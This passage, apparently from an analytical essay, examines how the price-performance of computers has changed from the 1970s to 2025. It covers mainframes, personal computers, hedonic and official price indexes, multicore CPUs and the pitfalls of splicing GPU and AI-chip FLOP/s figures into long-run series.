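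IBM's pricing is a weaker explanation for the slow progress. IBM took 60 to 75 percent of the industry's revenue, and Gordon estimates that it charged about 35 percent more than other mainframe makers for the same quality. In 1977 Amdahl, which sold computers that ran IBM's software, offered a machine with 1.5 times the price-performance of IBM's 370/168-3. But a constant premium doesn't change how fast price-performance improves, and Gordon found roughly the same premium in his data for 1977 to 1984. Even if the premium had grown from nothing to 50 percent in ten years, it would have slowed progress by only 4 percentage points a year. The sudden fall in prices around 1979 is consistent with IBM having delayed cheaper models, but doesn't prove that it did.

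The choice of machines probably had a larger effect on Nordhaus's estimate. Of the 46 machines that McCallum lists for 1975 to 1982, only the Altair and the Osborne-1 are microcomputers. The mix also moved back towards IBM's market. Seven of the 20 machines from 1975 to 1977 are PDP-11s or the Altair, while 14 of the 15 from 1980 to 1982 are IBM or IBM-compatible machines.

In the earlier group, the seven small machines had on average about 15 times the price-performance of the others. A shift of this size in the mix would roughly halve the average for the whole list and cut yearly growth over a decade by 7 or 8 percentage points. Nordhaus took his performance data for these years from McCallum, but his sample was smaller and may have had a different mix. His typical machine of 1980 cost $41,000, so he probably included a fair number of small computers.

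Adding those points to his 22 percent gives about 30 percent a year, still well below the pace of the 1950s, so a shortage of microcomputers in the sample is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown. Microcomputers also did not improve unusually fast once they were on sale. Gordon (1987), in *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices*, estimated that quality-adjusted prices of personal computers fell by 20 to 25 percent a year from 1982 to 1986, about the same as for mainframes from 1977 to 1984. The big saving came from the one-time switch to a small machine.

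Few buyers had switched by the mid-1970s. In 1975 mainframes accounted for 88 percent of US spending on computers and microcomputers for about 1 percent, according to the sales figures in Gordon's 1990 study, so the slowdown affected most of the money spent on computing. By 1984 the mainframe share had fallen to 46 percent, and microcomputers had reached 35 percent.

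## Microprocessors and personal computers, 1985 to 2005

Microprocessors began as slow chips for cheap machines, but by 2000 servers and even some supercomputers used them. As their use spread, the cost of computation fell faster than at any other time in the record. In Nordhaus's series, price-performance doubled about every 11 months from 1985 to 1995 and every 14 months after that, compared with every 3.2 years in the decade before. Official US price indexes show much slower progress, partly because economists disagree about how much a faster computer is worth.

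### Two personal computers

Comparing IBM's PC/AT of 1985 with Dell's PW420-1000 of 2000 shows where the gains came from. The prices and speeds come from McCallum and are not adjusted for inflation.

| | IBM PC/AT, 1985 | Dell PW420-1000, 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $4,950 | $2,500 | Halved |
| Clock speed | 6 MHz | 1,000 MHz | 167 times |
| Speed | 0.64 MIPS | 1,835 MIPS | 2,870 times |
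| MIPS per MHz | 0.11 | 1.84 | 17 times |
| MIPS per $1 million | 129 | 734,000 | 5,680 times |

Price-performance doubled every 1.2 years in nominal terms. US consumer prices rose by about 60 percent over the same period, so price-performance improved about 9,100-fold and doubled every 1.1 years after adjusting for inflation.

The choice of machine for 2000 makes little difference. Before adjusting for inflation, the doubling time is 1.3 years with a $2,999 Dell that ran at 600 MHz and 1.1 years with an $1,800 computer that had an AMD processor. The two speeds also come from different tests, Dhrystone for the IBM and SPEC CPU2000 for the Dell. If the conversion between the tests were off by a factor of three, the doubling time would change from 1.2 years to 1.1 or 1.4.

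### Faster clocks and more work per tick

A processor moves its work forward one step at each tick of its clock, which is a regular electrical pulse. At 6 MHz, the clock ticks six million times a second. Smaller transistors switch faster, which allows a faster clock. A processor can also do more work in each tick, depending mainly on its design.

Pipelining is one way to do more in each clock tick. The processor splits each instruction into steps, such as fetching it, decoding it and doing the arithmetic, and starts the next instruction before the previous one has finished. With five steps of one tick each, ten instructions take 14 ticks instead of 50. Shorter steps also allow a faster clock. A processor with several pipelines can start two or more instructions in the same tick, as long as none of them depends on another's result.

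Pipelining works best when instructions are simple and take similar amounts of time. In older designs, a single complex instruction might fetch two numbers from memory, add them and store the result. In the early 1980s designers introduced reduced instruction set computers, or RISC, which do the same job with several simple instructions.

Faster processors also needed faster access to data. A cache is a small, fast memory on or near the processor that holds recently used data. If main memory takes 20 clock cycles to respond and the cache takes one, a program that finds 95 percent of its data in the cache waits an average of about two cycles for each piece.

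Comparing chips at the same clock speed shows how much these changes improved performance. McCallum's table lists a 33 MHz Intel 386 at 4.3 MIPS and a 33 MHz 486, a later chip with a better pipeline and an on-chip cache, at 11.1. At 66 MHz, it lists a 486 at 25.6 MIPS and a Pentium, which could start two instructions per clock tick, at 64, though the Pentium's figure comes from a newer version of the test.

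During the 1990s, performance gains came to depend more on clock speed than on design. By 1993 a Dell with a 60 MHz Pentium had ten times the clock speed of the PC/AT and did about ten times as much work per tick. From then until 2000, clock speed rose another 17-fold, but work per tick did not quite double. Some of the early gain may come from the change of test, since the SPEC suites include floating-point arithmetic and Dhrystone does not.

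*Fundamentals of Computer Design* estimates the contribution of design differently. Microprocessor speed grew by about 35 percent a year before the mid-1980s, mostly because of better circuits, and by 58 percent a year afterwards. By 2001 the fastest microprocessors were about 15 times as fast as they would have been at the old rate. This calculation assumes that better circuits alone would have kept raising speed by 35 percent a year, which nobody can check. On that assumption, circuits account for about two-thirds of the later growth on a logarithmic scale, and design for the rest.

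### Why new designs could sell

A new instruction set is useless to customers whose programs won't run on it. According to Hennessy and Patterson, this mattered less by the 1980s because programmers had largely stopped writing in assembly language, which is tied to one kind of processor, and because Unix offered an operating system that did not belong to any one computer maker. A company with a new processor could therefore convert existing software instead of starting again.

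Personal computers mostly kept Intel's older and more complex instruction set, x86. Their processors began translating each x86 instruction into simple operations and running those on a RISC-style pipeline. By the late 1990s, chips had so many transistors that the translation used a negligible share of them. This design gave PC owners most of the benefit of RISC and let them keep using their existing programs.

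Mass production made microprocessors cheap. If a chip costs $100 million to design, a maker that sells 10,000 minicomputers must recover $10,000 from each one, while a maker that sells ten million PCs needs only $10 from each. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that 150 million desktop processors and four million server processors were sold in 2000.

Competition among makers of similar machines also reduced prices. *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, 2000) cites a study of IBM-compatible desktops from 1984 to 1991, in which quality-adjusted prices fell by 17.5 percent a year at the major manufacturers and by 24.6 percent at mail-order firms. In 1992 the major manufacturers cut their list prices to match their cheaper rivals, and in the paper's own data quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by more than half that year. The true fall was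 probably smaller, because many customers had already been paying less than list price.

Lower prices account directly for only a small part of the gain between the PC/AT and the Dell. Halving the price over 15 years adds less than five percentage points a year to the growth in price-performance, compared with 53 points from higher speed. Average PC prices rose during the 1980s and peaked in about 1989 according to Berndt and colleagues, or in 1991 according to the later data in *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* Competition may have contributed more by pushing chipmakers to release faster processors sooner than by lowering prices, but that effect can't be measured from these prices.

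The switch from larger machines to PCs makes the cost of computation appear to fall even faster in this period. By 1985 Digital had cut the price of a VAX-11/780 to $145,000, but the PC/AT had 19 times its price-performance. Price-performance doubled every 0.9 years from the VAX to the Dell of 2000, compared with every 1.2 years from the PC/AT to the Dell. Of the 63 machines McCallum lists for 1985, only one is a personal computer, while at least half of his ten for 2000 are. Nordhaus drew on McCallum's table, so the switch probably explains some of the rapid fall in his series.

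### How a hedonic index works

A statistician who wants to know how fast computer prices fell has to compare machines that keep changing. The hedonic method estimates what buyers pay for each feature and then asks what a machine with the same features would have cost a year later. Suppose the following computers differ only in speed:

| Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | $1,000 | Not sold |
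| 200 MHz | $1,400 | $980 |
| 400 MHz | $1,960 | $1,372 |
| 800 MHz | Not sold | $1,921 |

1. Compare machines within a year. Each doubling of speed raises the price by 40 percent.
2. Compare the two years at the same speed. Prices are 30 percent lower in year 2.
3. Set the index at 100 in year 1 and 70 in year 2.

With thousands of models, economists do the first two steps together by fitting an equation:

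ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + d

Here a sets the general level of prices, and d applies only in year 2. The elasticity b, which is 0.49 in this example, is the percentage rise in price that goes with a 1 percent rise in speed. The value of d is −0.357, and e^(−0.357) is 0.70, which gives the index of 70. Real studies add terms for memory, disk size, brand and other features.

In the example, the average price falls by only 2 percent, from $1,453 to $1,424. The hedonic index falls by 30 percent. An index like Nordhaus's, which divides price by speed, falls by 51 percent, because the fastest machine goes from $4.90 per MHz to $2.40. It counts a machine of twice the speed as two machines, while the hedonic index counts it as 1.4 machines, since that is the difference in price. For logarithmic rates, and with speed as the only feature,

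fall in price per unit of speed = hedonic fall + (1 − b) × growth in speed

In the example this is 71 = 36 + 0.51 × 69, after rounding.

The simplest alternative is to follow only models that are on sale in both years, but this fails when products change quickly. In one study of laptops from 1990 to 1998, no model appeared in more than one year. The method also misses the savings when a new model is better value than the one it replaces. For PCs from 1989 to 1992, the average price fell by 11 percent a year, and the price of unchanged models fell by 19 percent. *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* (Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, 1993) puts the hedonic, or quality-adjusted, fall at about 30 percent a year.

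### Why official prices fell more slowly

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, had no quality adjustment for computers until 1986. It simply assumed that their price never changed. It then adopted a hedonic index for mainframes, developed with IBM. Nordhaus compared later official indexes with academic studies and his own series:

| Index | Period | Real fall per year |
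|---|---|---|
| National accounts, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| National accounts, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 17.8% |
| National accounts, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
| Producer prices, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | 50.5% |
| Berndt and Rappaport, personal computers | 1989–1999 | 38.3% |
| Chwelos, desktop computers | 1990–1998 | 37.2% |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
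| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

He states that his rates are logarithmic. Over 35 years, 18.7 percent a year makes computers about 700 times cheaper, while 50.7 percent makes computation about 50 million times cheaper. (His text gives 23 percent for the official computer index over the same period, which doesn't match his table.)

Part of the difference arises because the national accounts series also covers printers, disk drives and larger computers. Since 1990, the official index for personal computers alone has fallen almost 11 points a year faster than the national accounts series, but it has still fallen only half as fast as Nordhaus's series over roughly the same years.

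Nordhaus first argued that official indexes value computers by their components rather than by the work they can do. Holdway confirms in *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics used hedonic models only to value changes in particular technical features. An earlier version of the bureau's model included clock speed, memory and disk size, but no performance benchmark.

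Clock speed can be a poor guide to performance. In 2001 a Dell with a 1,300 MHz Pentium 4 had a 39 percent faster clock than one with a 933 MHz Pentium III. It scored only 10 percent higher on SPEC's integer tests, but 74 percent higher on the floating-point tests.

Hedonic studies that replaced technical features with benchmarks found almost the same price trends. Berndt and colleagues report that Chwelos estimated that desktop prices fell by about 32 percent a year using benchmarks and 35 percent using technical features. For laptops, the estimates were 39.6 and 40.0 percent. In *A New Look at Prices of Personal Computers, Tablets, and Cell Phones*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2016) cite nearly identical price trends for desktops from 1976 to 1999 using a performance measure and using clock speed. Clock speeds and processor designs usually improved together, so the technical features probably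 captured most of the value of better designs.

Nordhaus's own table contains evidence that pricing components explains little of the gap, contrary to his explanation. Chwelos's figure of 37.2 percent comes from a performance measure, yet it is 20 percentage points below Nordhaus's figure for 1990 to 2002. The official index for semiconductors, which are components, fell almost as fast as Nordhaus's series.

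He gave more weight to his other explanation, that computers increasingly did much besides compute. In the $809 Dell of 2005, the $218 processor was 27 percent of the price. The rest paid for disks, ports, software, assembly and so on. A price index for the whole machine averages the fast-falling price of computing with the slower-falling prices of everything else.

To estimate how much a computer's other parts could affect his results, Nordhaus assumed that computation made up all of a computer's price in 1965 but only a quarter in 2005. With the other parts excluded, the price of computation fell by 48 percent a year instead of 45, which widens the gap with official prices by three points. The other parts can explain that gap only if their prices fell slowly. If the processor made up 27 percent of a computer's price and its cost fell at Nordhaus's 57.5 percent a year, the price of the rest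 would have to fall by about 18 percent a year to produce the official 28.6 percent. That rate is plausible for software, cases and assembly, but too slow for memory and disks.

The effect also appears in the hedonic studies. A computer with a processor twice as fast has the same case and screen, so it doesn't sell for twice as much. In Berndt and colleagues' data on desktops, the elasticity of price with respect to clock speed averaged 0.69 in 1984–1989, 0.53 in 1990–1994 and 0.72 in 1995–1999. If speed grew by 53 percent a year, as it did between the PC/AT and the Dell, these elasticities would produce a gap of 15 to 25 points between a price per unit of speed and a hedonic index. That is enough to account for the 20-point difference between the academic studies and Nordhaus's series, although hedonic indexes also adjust for bigger memories and disks, which narrows the gap.

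Some of that 20-point gap may come from mixing two ways of expressing an annual rate. One of Berndt and colleagues' price indexes for desktops falls 116-fold from 1989 to 1999, before adjusting for inflation. That is 48 percent a year on the logarithmic scale, or 38 percent as an ordinary yearly fall. Nordhaus's figure of 38.3 percent for a closely related study is suspiciously close to the ordinary rate. If he put an ordinary rate into a table of logarithmic ones, the inflation-adjusted figure should be about 50 percent, and the gap with his own series shrinks to about eight points.

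Hedonic indexes also differ from one another. Berndt and colleagues found that the value of each feature changed almost every year, so the measured price decline depends on which machine they price. Prices fell 112-fold from 1989 to 1999 if each yearly comparison uses the features of the previous year's average desktop, but only 19-fold if it uses those of the current year's. These are logarithmic rates of 47 and 30 percent a year, a difference almost as large as the one Nordhaus was trying to explain.

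### Speed on everyday programs

Nordhaus's series may also overstate how much faster PCs became for ordinary users. It rises 62 percent a year from 1992 to 2002, compared with 52 percent on WorldBench. The standard errors are three and two points, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but the two estimates use different machines, 37 for his series and 47 for WorldBench.

Some of the difference may arise because SPEC's tests mainly measure the processor, memory and compiler, while everyday programs also wait for disks and other parts. If an office task takes ten seconds, eight for the processor and two for the disk, a processor ten times as fast cuts the total to 2.8 seconds, which makes the task only about 3.6 times as fast.

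Nordhaus's smaller comparisons can't settle which rate is right. SPEC and WorldBench gave almost the same growth rate for seven machines, but the standard error of the SPEC estimate was 20 points, so the agreement could easily be due to chance. When he compared WorldBench with SYSmark98 on the same six machines and three programs, the average scores differed by as much as 17 percent.

Performance-based and hedonic estimates of how fast desktop prices fell in the 1990s nearly agree under some choices of benchmark and index. WorldBench gives a decline of 52 percent a year, close to the 50 percent, after inflation, from Berndt and colleagues' faster-falling indexes. Their index based on the current year's average desktop gives only about 32 percent.

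## Central processors since 2005

Faster clocks provided most of the gain in personal computer speed in the late 1990s, but clock speeds levelled off within a few years. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that the clock speed of Intel's desktop processors averaged 2.38 GHz for chips introduced in 2000–2004 and 3.02 GHz for those introduced in 2010–2013, a rise of 27 percent. Transistors kept shrinking, and Intel halved the area of a component about every two years from 1994 to 2014.

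### Heat and the move to several cores

A transistor uses energy each time it switches, so a faster clock means more heat. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the charge a transistor takes for each volt. For decades, manufacturers reduced size, capacitance and voltage together. If all three fall by 30 percent, the clock can run 43 percent faster and each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power. Twice as many transistors fit on the chip, so its total power stays the same.

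This relationship, known as Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, broke down around 2004. Voltage could not fall much further, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off. With voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor by the same amount leaves its power use unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1.0), so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat.

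Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. If engineers cut a core's clock speed and voltage by 20 percent each, its power falls to 0.8³, or 51 percent, of its original level. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and can do 1.6 times the work, provided there is work for both. Intel's desktop chips of 2010–2013 had three cores on average.

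### What extra cores add to a benchmark score

SPEC publishes a speed score, which depends on how long a computer takes to finish one task, and a rate score, which depends on how much work it finishes in a given time when it runs several copies of a task at once. Suppose a program takes 60 seconds on one core. Four cores can finish four copies in 60 seconds, which quadruples the rate score. But if each step of the program depends on the one before, a single copy still takes 60 seconds, so the speed score doesn't change.

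In many programs, only part of the work can be divided among cores. If a program takes 60 seconds on one core and 80 percent of its work can be divided among four, one copy takes 12 + 48 ÷ 4 = 24 seconds, which is 2.5 times as fast. No number of cores could make it more than five times as fast, because 12 seconds of the work can't be divided. Rate scores also gain somewhat less than the number of cores suggests, because the cores share memory.

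Coyle and Hampton fitted growth rates to thousands of SPEC results. Converted to ordinary yearly growth, they are:

| Performance measure | Before 2005 | 2005–2015 | After 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, speed | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| Integer, rate | 32% | 42% | 20% |
| Floating point, speed | 36% | 25% | 14% |
| Floating point, rate | 22% | 39% | 19% |

The two integer scores grew equally fast while most chips had one core. After 2005, the speed score grew half as fast as before, and the rate score grew faster. Desktop chips gained less from extra cores than these figures suggest, probably because SPEC's results come mainly from servers. According to Byrne and colleagues, the performance of Intel's desktop chips grew by 60 percent a year in the 1990s but, even on the rate measure, by only 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013.

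The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) extends the record of SPEC integer scores to 2025. It finds that scores grew 26 percent a year on the test suites of the 1990s, 14 percent on those of 2000 and 2007, and 10.5 percent on the 2017 suite. Average performance took about ten years to rise tenfold after 1992, and another twenty to rise tenfold again.

### Coyle and Hampton's update of Nordhaus

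Coyle and Hampton measured the cost of computation by matching SPEC scores to chip prices. They linked scores from the 2000, 2006 and 2017 test suites using computers that had scores on more than one suite, although SPEC warns that no conversion formula works for every machine.

Coyle and Hampton took prices from three hardware websites, including archived yearly copies of a PassMark page that appears to get its prices from Amazon and eBay. Where the sites disagreed, they averaged the prices. For computers with several processors, they multiplied the price of one by the number of processors, which probably overstates the cost. They then adjusted for inflation and applied Nordhaus's assumptions about interest, depreciation and hours of use. This left 204 to 299 observations for each measure.

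Their results are easy to misread, because the paper labels base-10 logarithms as percentages. The "1.4%" average decline after 2015 is really a fall in cost of 3.2 percent a year. As doubling times for price-performance, the estimates are:

| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, speed | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 13 years |
| Integer, rate | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
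| Floating point, speed | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | Halved every 5 years |
| Floating point, rate | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Average of the four rates | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

Over the whole period, the cost of computation fell about 530-fold on the integer rate measure but only 15-fold on floating-point speed.

The 21-year average depends heavily on floating-point speed, and without that measure it is about eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the shortages after 2020 may have raised the cost of floating-point computing. But floating-point speed scores were still growing by 14 percent a year, so chip prices would have had to rise by about 30 percent a year, or almost sevenfold in seven years. A more likely cause is a shift in the sample towards expensive chips with many cores, which add little to a speed score. (The calculation is rough,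 because the growth in performance comes from 4,902 results and the growth in cost from 208.)

The estimates for 2000–2005 have a similar problem. Speed and rate scores should give the same trend for single-core chips, and for integer performance they do. But price-performance doubled every 2.7 years on one measure and every 1.2 years on the other. The difference probably comes from which chips had prices, so the average may overstate the 2005 slowdown, which is not statistically significant for integer speed.

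### GPUs and cloud computing

Coyle and Hampton also combined CPUs with GPUs, whose price-performance doubled every 3.7 years after 2015. They had no data on how much computing people did on each, so they tried three sets of weights. In the first, GPUs start at 1 percent of use in 2006 and their share grows by 10 percent a year. In the second, that share grows by 30 percent a year and reaches about half by 2022. The third follows the GPU share of computing power in the Top500, a list of the fastest supercomputers, and ends at 45 percent.

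The combined doubling time for 2015–2022 depends mostly on the assumption about GPU use. It is 16 years if GPU use grew slowly, 5.1 years with the supercomputer weights and 3.6 years if GPU use grew quickly. The last figure is slightly shorter than the doubling time for GPUs alone, because the index also counts the switch from CPUs to cheaper GPU computing as a fall in cost.

Amazon's hourly charges for two popular sizes of cloud server, adjusted for hardware improvements, fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the UK market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. In *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, Hampton (2023) estimates that these adjusted prices fell more than tenfold in a decade. Price-performance therefore doubled at least every three years on average, but much of the gain came from the price cuts around late 2013.

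### When the slowdown began

The abstract of the 2023 working paper dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, "but not earlier". The abstract of the published article, *21st century progress in computing*, changes the date to 2010 without giving a reason. Its other conclusions are the same.

A different choice of break dates could explain the change. The working paper's main regression allows the trend to bend only in 2005 and 2015. In an appendix, Coyle and Hampton moved the bends to 2006, 2013 and 2017. With those dates, average price-performance doubled every 2.0 years until 2006 and every 2.4 years until 2013, did not measurably improve until 2017, and doubled every 4.7 years after that. The same data show a sharp slowdown in 2005 with the first set of dates and a mild one in 2006 with the second. Revised data could also have moved the date to 2010, and Hampton had already mentioned a slight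 slowdown around that year in a post on the working paper.

Older evidence also suggests a slowdown before the mid-2010s. In 2015 AI Impacts estimated that price-performance over the previous six to eight years had grown at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years. Growth probably slowed somewhat in the 2000s and then slowed more after about 2013.

### Why the official index stopped falling

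The decline in the US producer price index for microprocessors slowed much more abruptly, from 48 percent a year between 2000 and 2004 to 6 percent a year between 2009 and 2013. Byrne and colleagues traced most of the slowdown to Intel's list prices.

The index followed only chips on sale in both of the periods being compared, which worked while Intel cut the prices of old chips as better ones appeared. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release. It did the same for about 60 percent of those introduced in 2004–2009 and about 20 percent of those introduced in 2010–2012.

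A price index that tracks only changes in each chip's own list price stays flat if those prices never change, however much new chips improve. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of Intel's i5-6400, which went on sale for $182 in 2015. In 2017 Intel replaced it with the i5-7400, which cost the same and had an 11 percent faster base clock. Buyers got more for their money, but neither chip's price had changed.

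Byrne and colleagues estimated new price indexes with the hedonic method, which compares chips of equal quality. In their preferred version, they measured quality by SPEC scores and used only prices from each chip's first year on sale.

| Fall in price per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| SPEC scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
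| SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

Byrne and colleagues left out later list prices because these may not reflect what most buyers paid. Intel may have given large customers unlisted discounts on older chips, or charged the full price and sold few of them. Either way, using those list prices understates how fast prices fell. The economist Kenneth Flamm doubted the discount explanation because he found no break after 2006 in the relationship between Intel's list prices and retail prices. Byrne and colleagues replied that retail prices are not evidence of what discounts large buyers received.

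For this period, the choice of quality measure matters even more than the choice of prices, though it hardly mattered in the 1990s. After 2004, clock speed stalled while better designs and extra cores kept raising performance, so an index based largely on clock speed misses much of the improvement.

The price fall of 42 percent a year overstates the growth in price-performance, however. In these regressions, a chip with 10 percent more performance sold for about 28 percent more, so a new chip that is 10 percent faster at the old price counts as a price cut of 22 percent. For whole PCs in the 1990s, the fall in price understated the growth in price-performance.

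Price divided by performance declined more slowly. The list prices of new chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and rate scores rose by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Together, these trends imply that the ratio of performance to price doubled about every 1.9 years, before adjusting for inflation.

Progress appears slower over a longer period in Adams and Sawyer's figures. The average PassMark score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, doubling every 6.4 years, or about every 5.5 years after adjusting for inflation. The average includes older chips still on sale, and the period includes the slow years after 2013. Byrne and colleagues make a convincing case that the official index was wrong, but their 42 percent figure is a poor guide to the growth of computing power per dollar.

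The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since switched its index to hedonic regressions and, according to Adams and Sawyer, now leaves out chips more than 15 months old. In 2024 the bureau also began correcting for a bias that arises when it converts logarithms of prices back into dollars, as *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* explains.

### Prices up to 2025

Data up to October 2025 show the slowdown continuing. In *Cloudspecs* (2026), Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis ran SPEC's integer tests on Amazon cloud servers introduced over ten years and divided the results by the hourly rental price. Performance per dollar rose about threefold, but only about twofold excluding servers with Graviton, Amazon's own processor. On two database tests, it rose 2 to 2.5 times.

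More cores did not make computing much cheaper. The largest server in Amazon's compute-optimised range had 18 cores in 2015 and 192 in 2023, but its price rose too. Higher profit margins at Amazon don't seem to be the main reason, because Steinert and colleagues estimated that the computing per dollar of AMD's server chips, at list prices, grew by a factor of only 1.7 between 2017 and 2025.

US consumer prices rose by about a third over these years. After adjusting for this inflation, price-performance doubled roughly every five years on Amazon's servers, or every seven without Graviton, and about every seven years for AMD's chips. These doubling times are close to Coyle and Hampton's estimates of 5.9 and 7.2 years for the rate measures after 2015. For AI chips, the research group Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.

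## Graphics processors and AI chips in the long series

A chart of price-performance that follows only central processors flattens after 2005. People who extend the older charts switch to GPUs and, more recently, to chips made only for AI, to keep the line climbing. The switch is reasonable because these chips are now the cheapest way to do many large calculations. But their speeds are taken from specification sheets and cover only arithmetic, whereas the speeds of earlier computers came from timing whole programs or from indexes such as Knight's, which also includes memory and waiting time.

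### What a GPU's speed counts

A central processor uses much of its circuitry to run one stream of instructions quickly. It predicts which way a program will branch, reorders instructions to reduce delays, and has large caches. A GPU devotes more of the chip to arithmetic units, and a single instruction drives dozens of them at once, each operating on a different number.

This design best suits matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a billion multiplications and nearly as many additions. None of the million results depends on another, so the chip can compute many at once. It also uses each input number 1,000 times, which means it rarely has to wait for new data.

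Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that matrix multiplication dominates AI work. Chipmakers therefore added circuits that do nothing but multiply small blocks of two matrices in a single operation. Nvidia calls its version tensor cores. Google designed its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) around such circuits, and the first TPU had 29 times the throughput of a central processor when running neural networks.

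A chip with matrix circuits has one peak speed for general arithmetic and others for matrix arithmetic on 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Nvidia often quotes a further rate, twice as high, for matrices in which half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern. None of these figures shows how fast the chip would run a payroll program or a compiler, the kind of work that Knight's index and SPEC's integer tests cover.

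### Joining FLOP/s to the older measures

Nordhaus measured computing power in units equal to the speed of a clerk with a pencil, but he had no rating on this scale for IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer that reached 280,600 billion FLOP/s in 2006. He applied what he called a rough ratio of 475 units per FLOP/s, which made the machine equal to 133 million billion clerks and about 53,000 times as powerful as the best personal computer on his list.

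The ratio is plausible for the processors of the time. It puts that personal computer at about 5 billion FLOP/s, or one or two operations per clock tick for a 3 GHz chip. It may not suit a GPU, which can do far more arithmetic for each general instruction it can handle.

Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS falls as MIPS rises. AI Impacts quotes their estimate that FLOP/s scale as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a machine with ten times the MIPS has only 7.8 times the FLOP/s. Conversely, ten times the FLOP/s corresponds to 13 times the MIPS.

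This small difference in the exponent matters over a large range. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card performs about 83 trillion FLOP/s, roughly 16,000 times as many as Nordhaus's best personal computer. The card is therefore roughly 16,000 times as powerful under his fixed ratio, but about 52,000 times as powerful with the 0.89 exponent.

The exponent probably adjusts the conversion in the wrong direction for GPUs. It gives faster machines more MIPS per FLOP/s, but the giant parallel machines after 1995 in McCallum's table have only about a quarter as many MIPS per FLOP/s as Nordhaus's ratio implies. A GPU is more like these machines than like a desktop processor, so its FLOP/s should convert into fewer MIPS. The same card can move up or down by a factor of 13 depending on which of the three conversions a chart uses.

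### One card, several points on the chart

The RTX 4090, a card for video games, went on sale in 2022 for $1,600. Its 16,384 general arithmetic units can each do a multiplication and an addition per clock cycle at 2.52 GHz, for a total of 82.6 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post that argues for double-exponential growth, gives the card's matrix speeds and cites Nvidia's description of the chip as one source.

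| Arithmetic | Trillion operations per second | Billion operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general | 82.6 | 52 |
| 16-bit, matrix | 330 | 206 |
| 8-bit, matrix | 661 | 413 |
| 8-bit, matrix, half the numbers zero | 1,321 | 826 |

The card's 8-bit matrix figure is eight times the 32-bit one. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, using one figure instead of the other shifts the card's place in the series by seven and a half years of progress.

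It can also reverse a ranking. The post's table labels the RTX 4090's 82.6 trillion operations per second as an 8-bit speed and lists 3,958 trillion for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip it prices at $30,603. On those numbers, the H100 has 2.5 times the price-performance of the RTX 4090. But the H100's figure is for matrices that are half zeros. When both are compared on the same kind of arithmetic, the RTX 4090 has 6.4 times the price-performance of the H100.

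Epoch AI reduces this problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, the RTX 4090 performs about 2,640 trillion bit-operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic and 5,290 trillion in 8-bit matrix arithmetic. The gap shrinks from eightfold to twofold, and the remaining difference comes from the matrix circuits.

The larger distortion comes from putting a GPU in the same series as a central processor. By Nordhaus's figures, a billion FLOP/s cost about $865 on a Dell personal computer of 2004. On the RTX 4090 it cost 1.9 cents, a 45,000-fold fall in 18 years before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, price-performance doubled every 1.2 years, as fast as in the best years of the personal computer. With the 8-bit figure, the doubling time is just under a year.

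Neither kind of chip improved that fast. GPUs doubled their price-performance about every 2.5 years over most of this period, which would be a gain of about 150 times in 18 years. The remaining factor of 300 comes from switching from a measured speed to a theoretical peak, from a whole computer to a card that needs one, and from general programs to parallel arithmetic. Leaving out the computer has the smallest effect, since including one at $1,000 would reduce the card's price-performance by a factor of 1.6. A line drawn from the Dell to the RTX 4090 makes this one-time gain look like 18 years of steady progress.

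### How fast GPUs have improved

Among GPUs alone, the measured rates are slower and depend on which chips are in the sample.

| Hardware | Period | Speed measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest hardware for its speed (AI Impacts) | About 2011–2017 | 32-bit peak | 3.0–4.8 years |
| 470 GPU models | 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 2.5 years |
| GPUs typical of AI research | 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 2.1 years |
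| AI chips, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 1.7 years |

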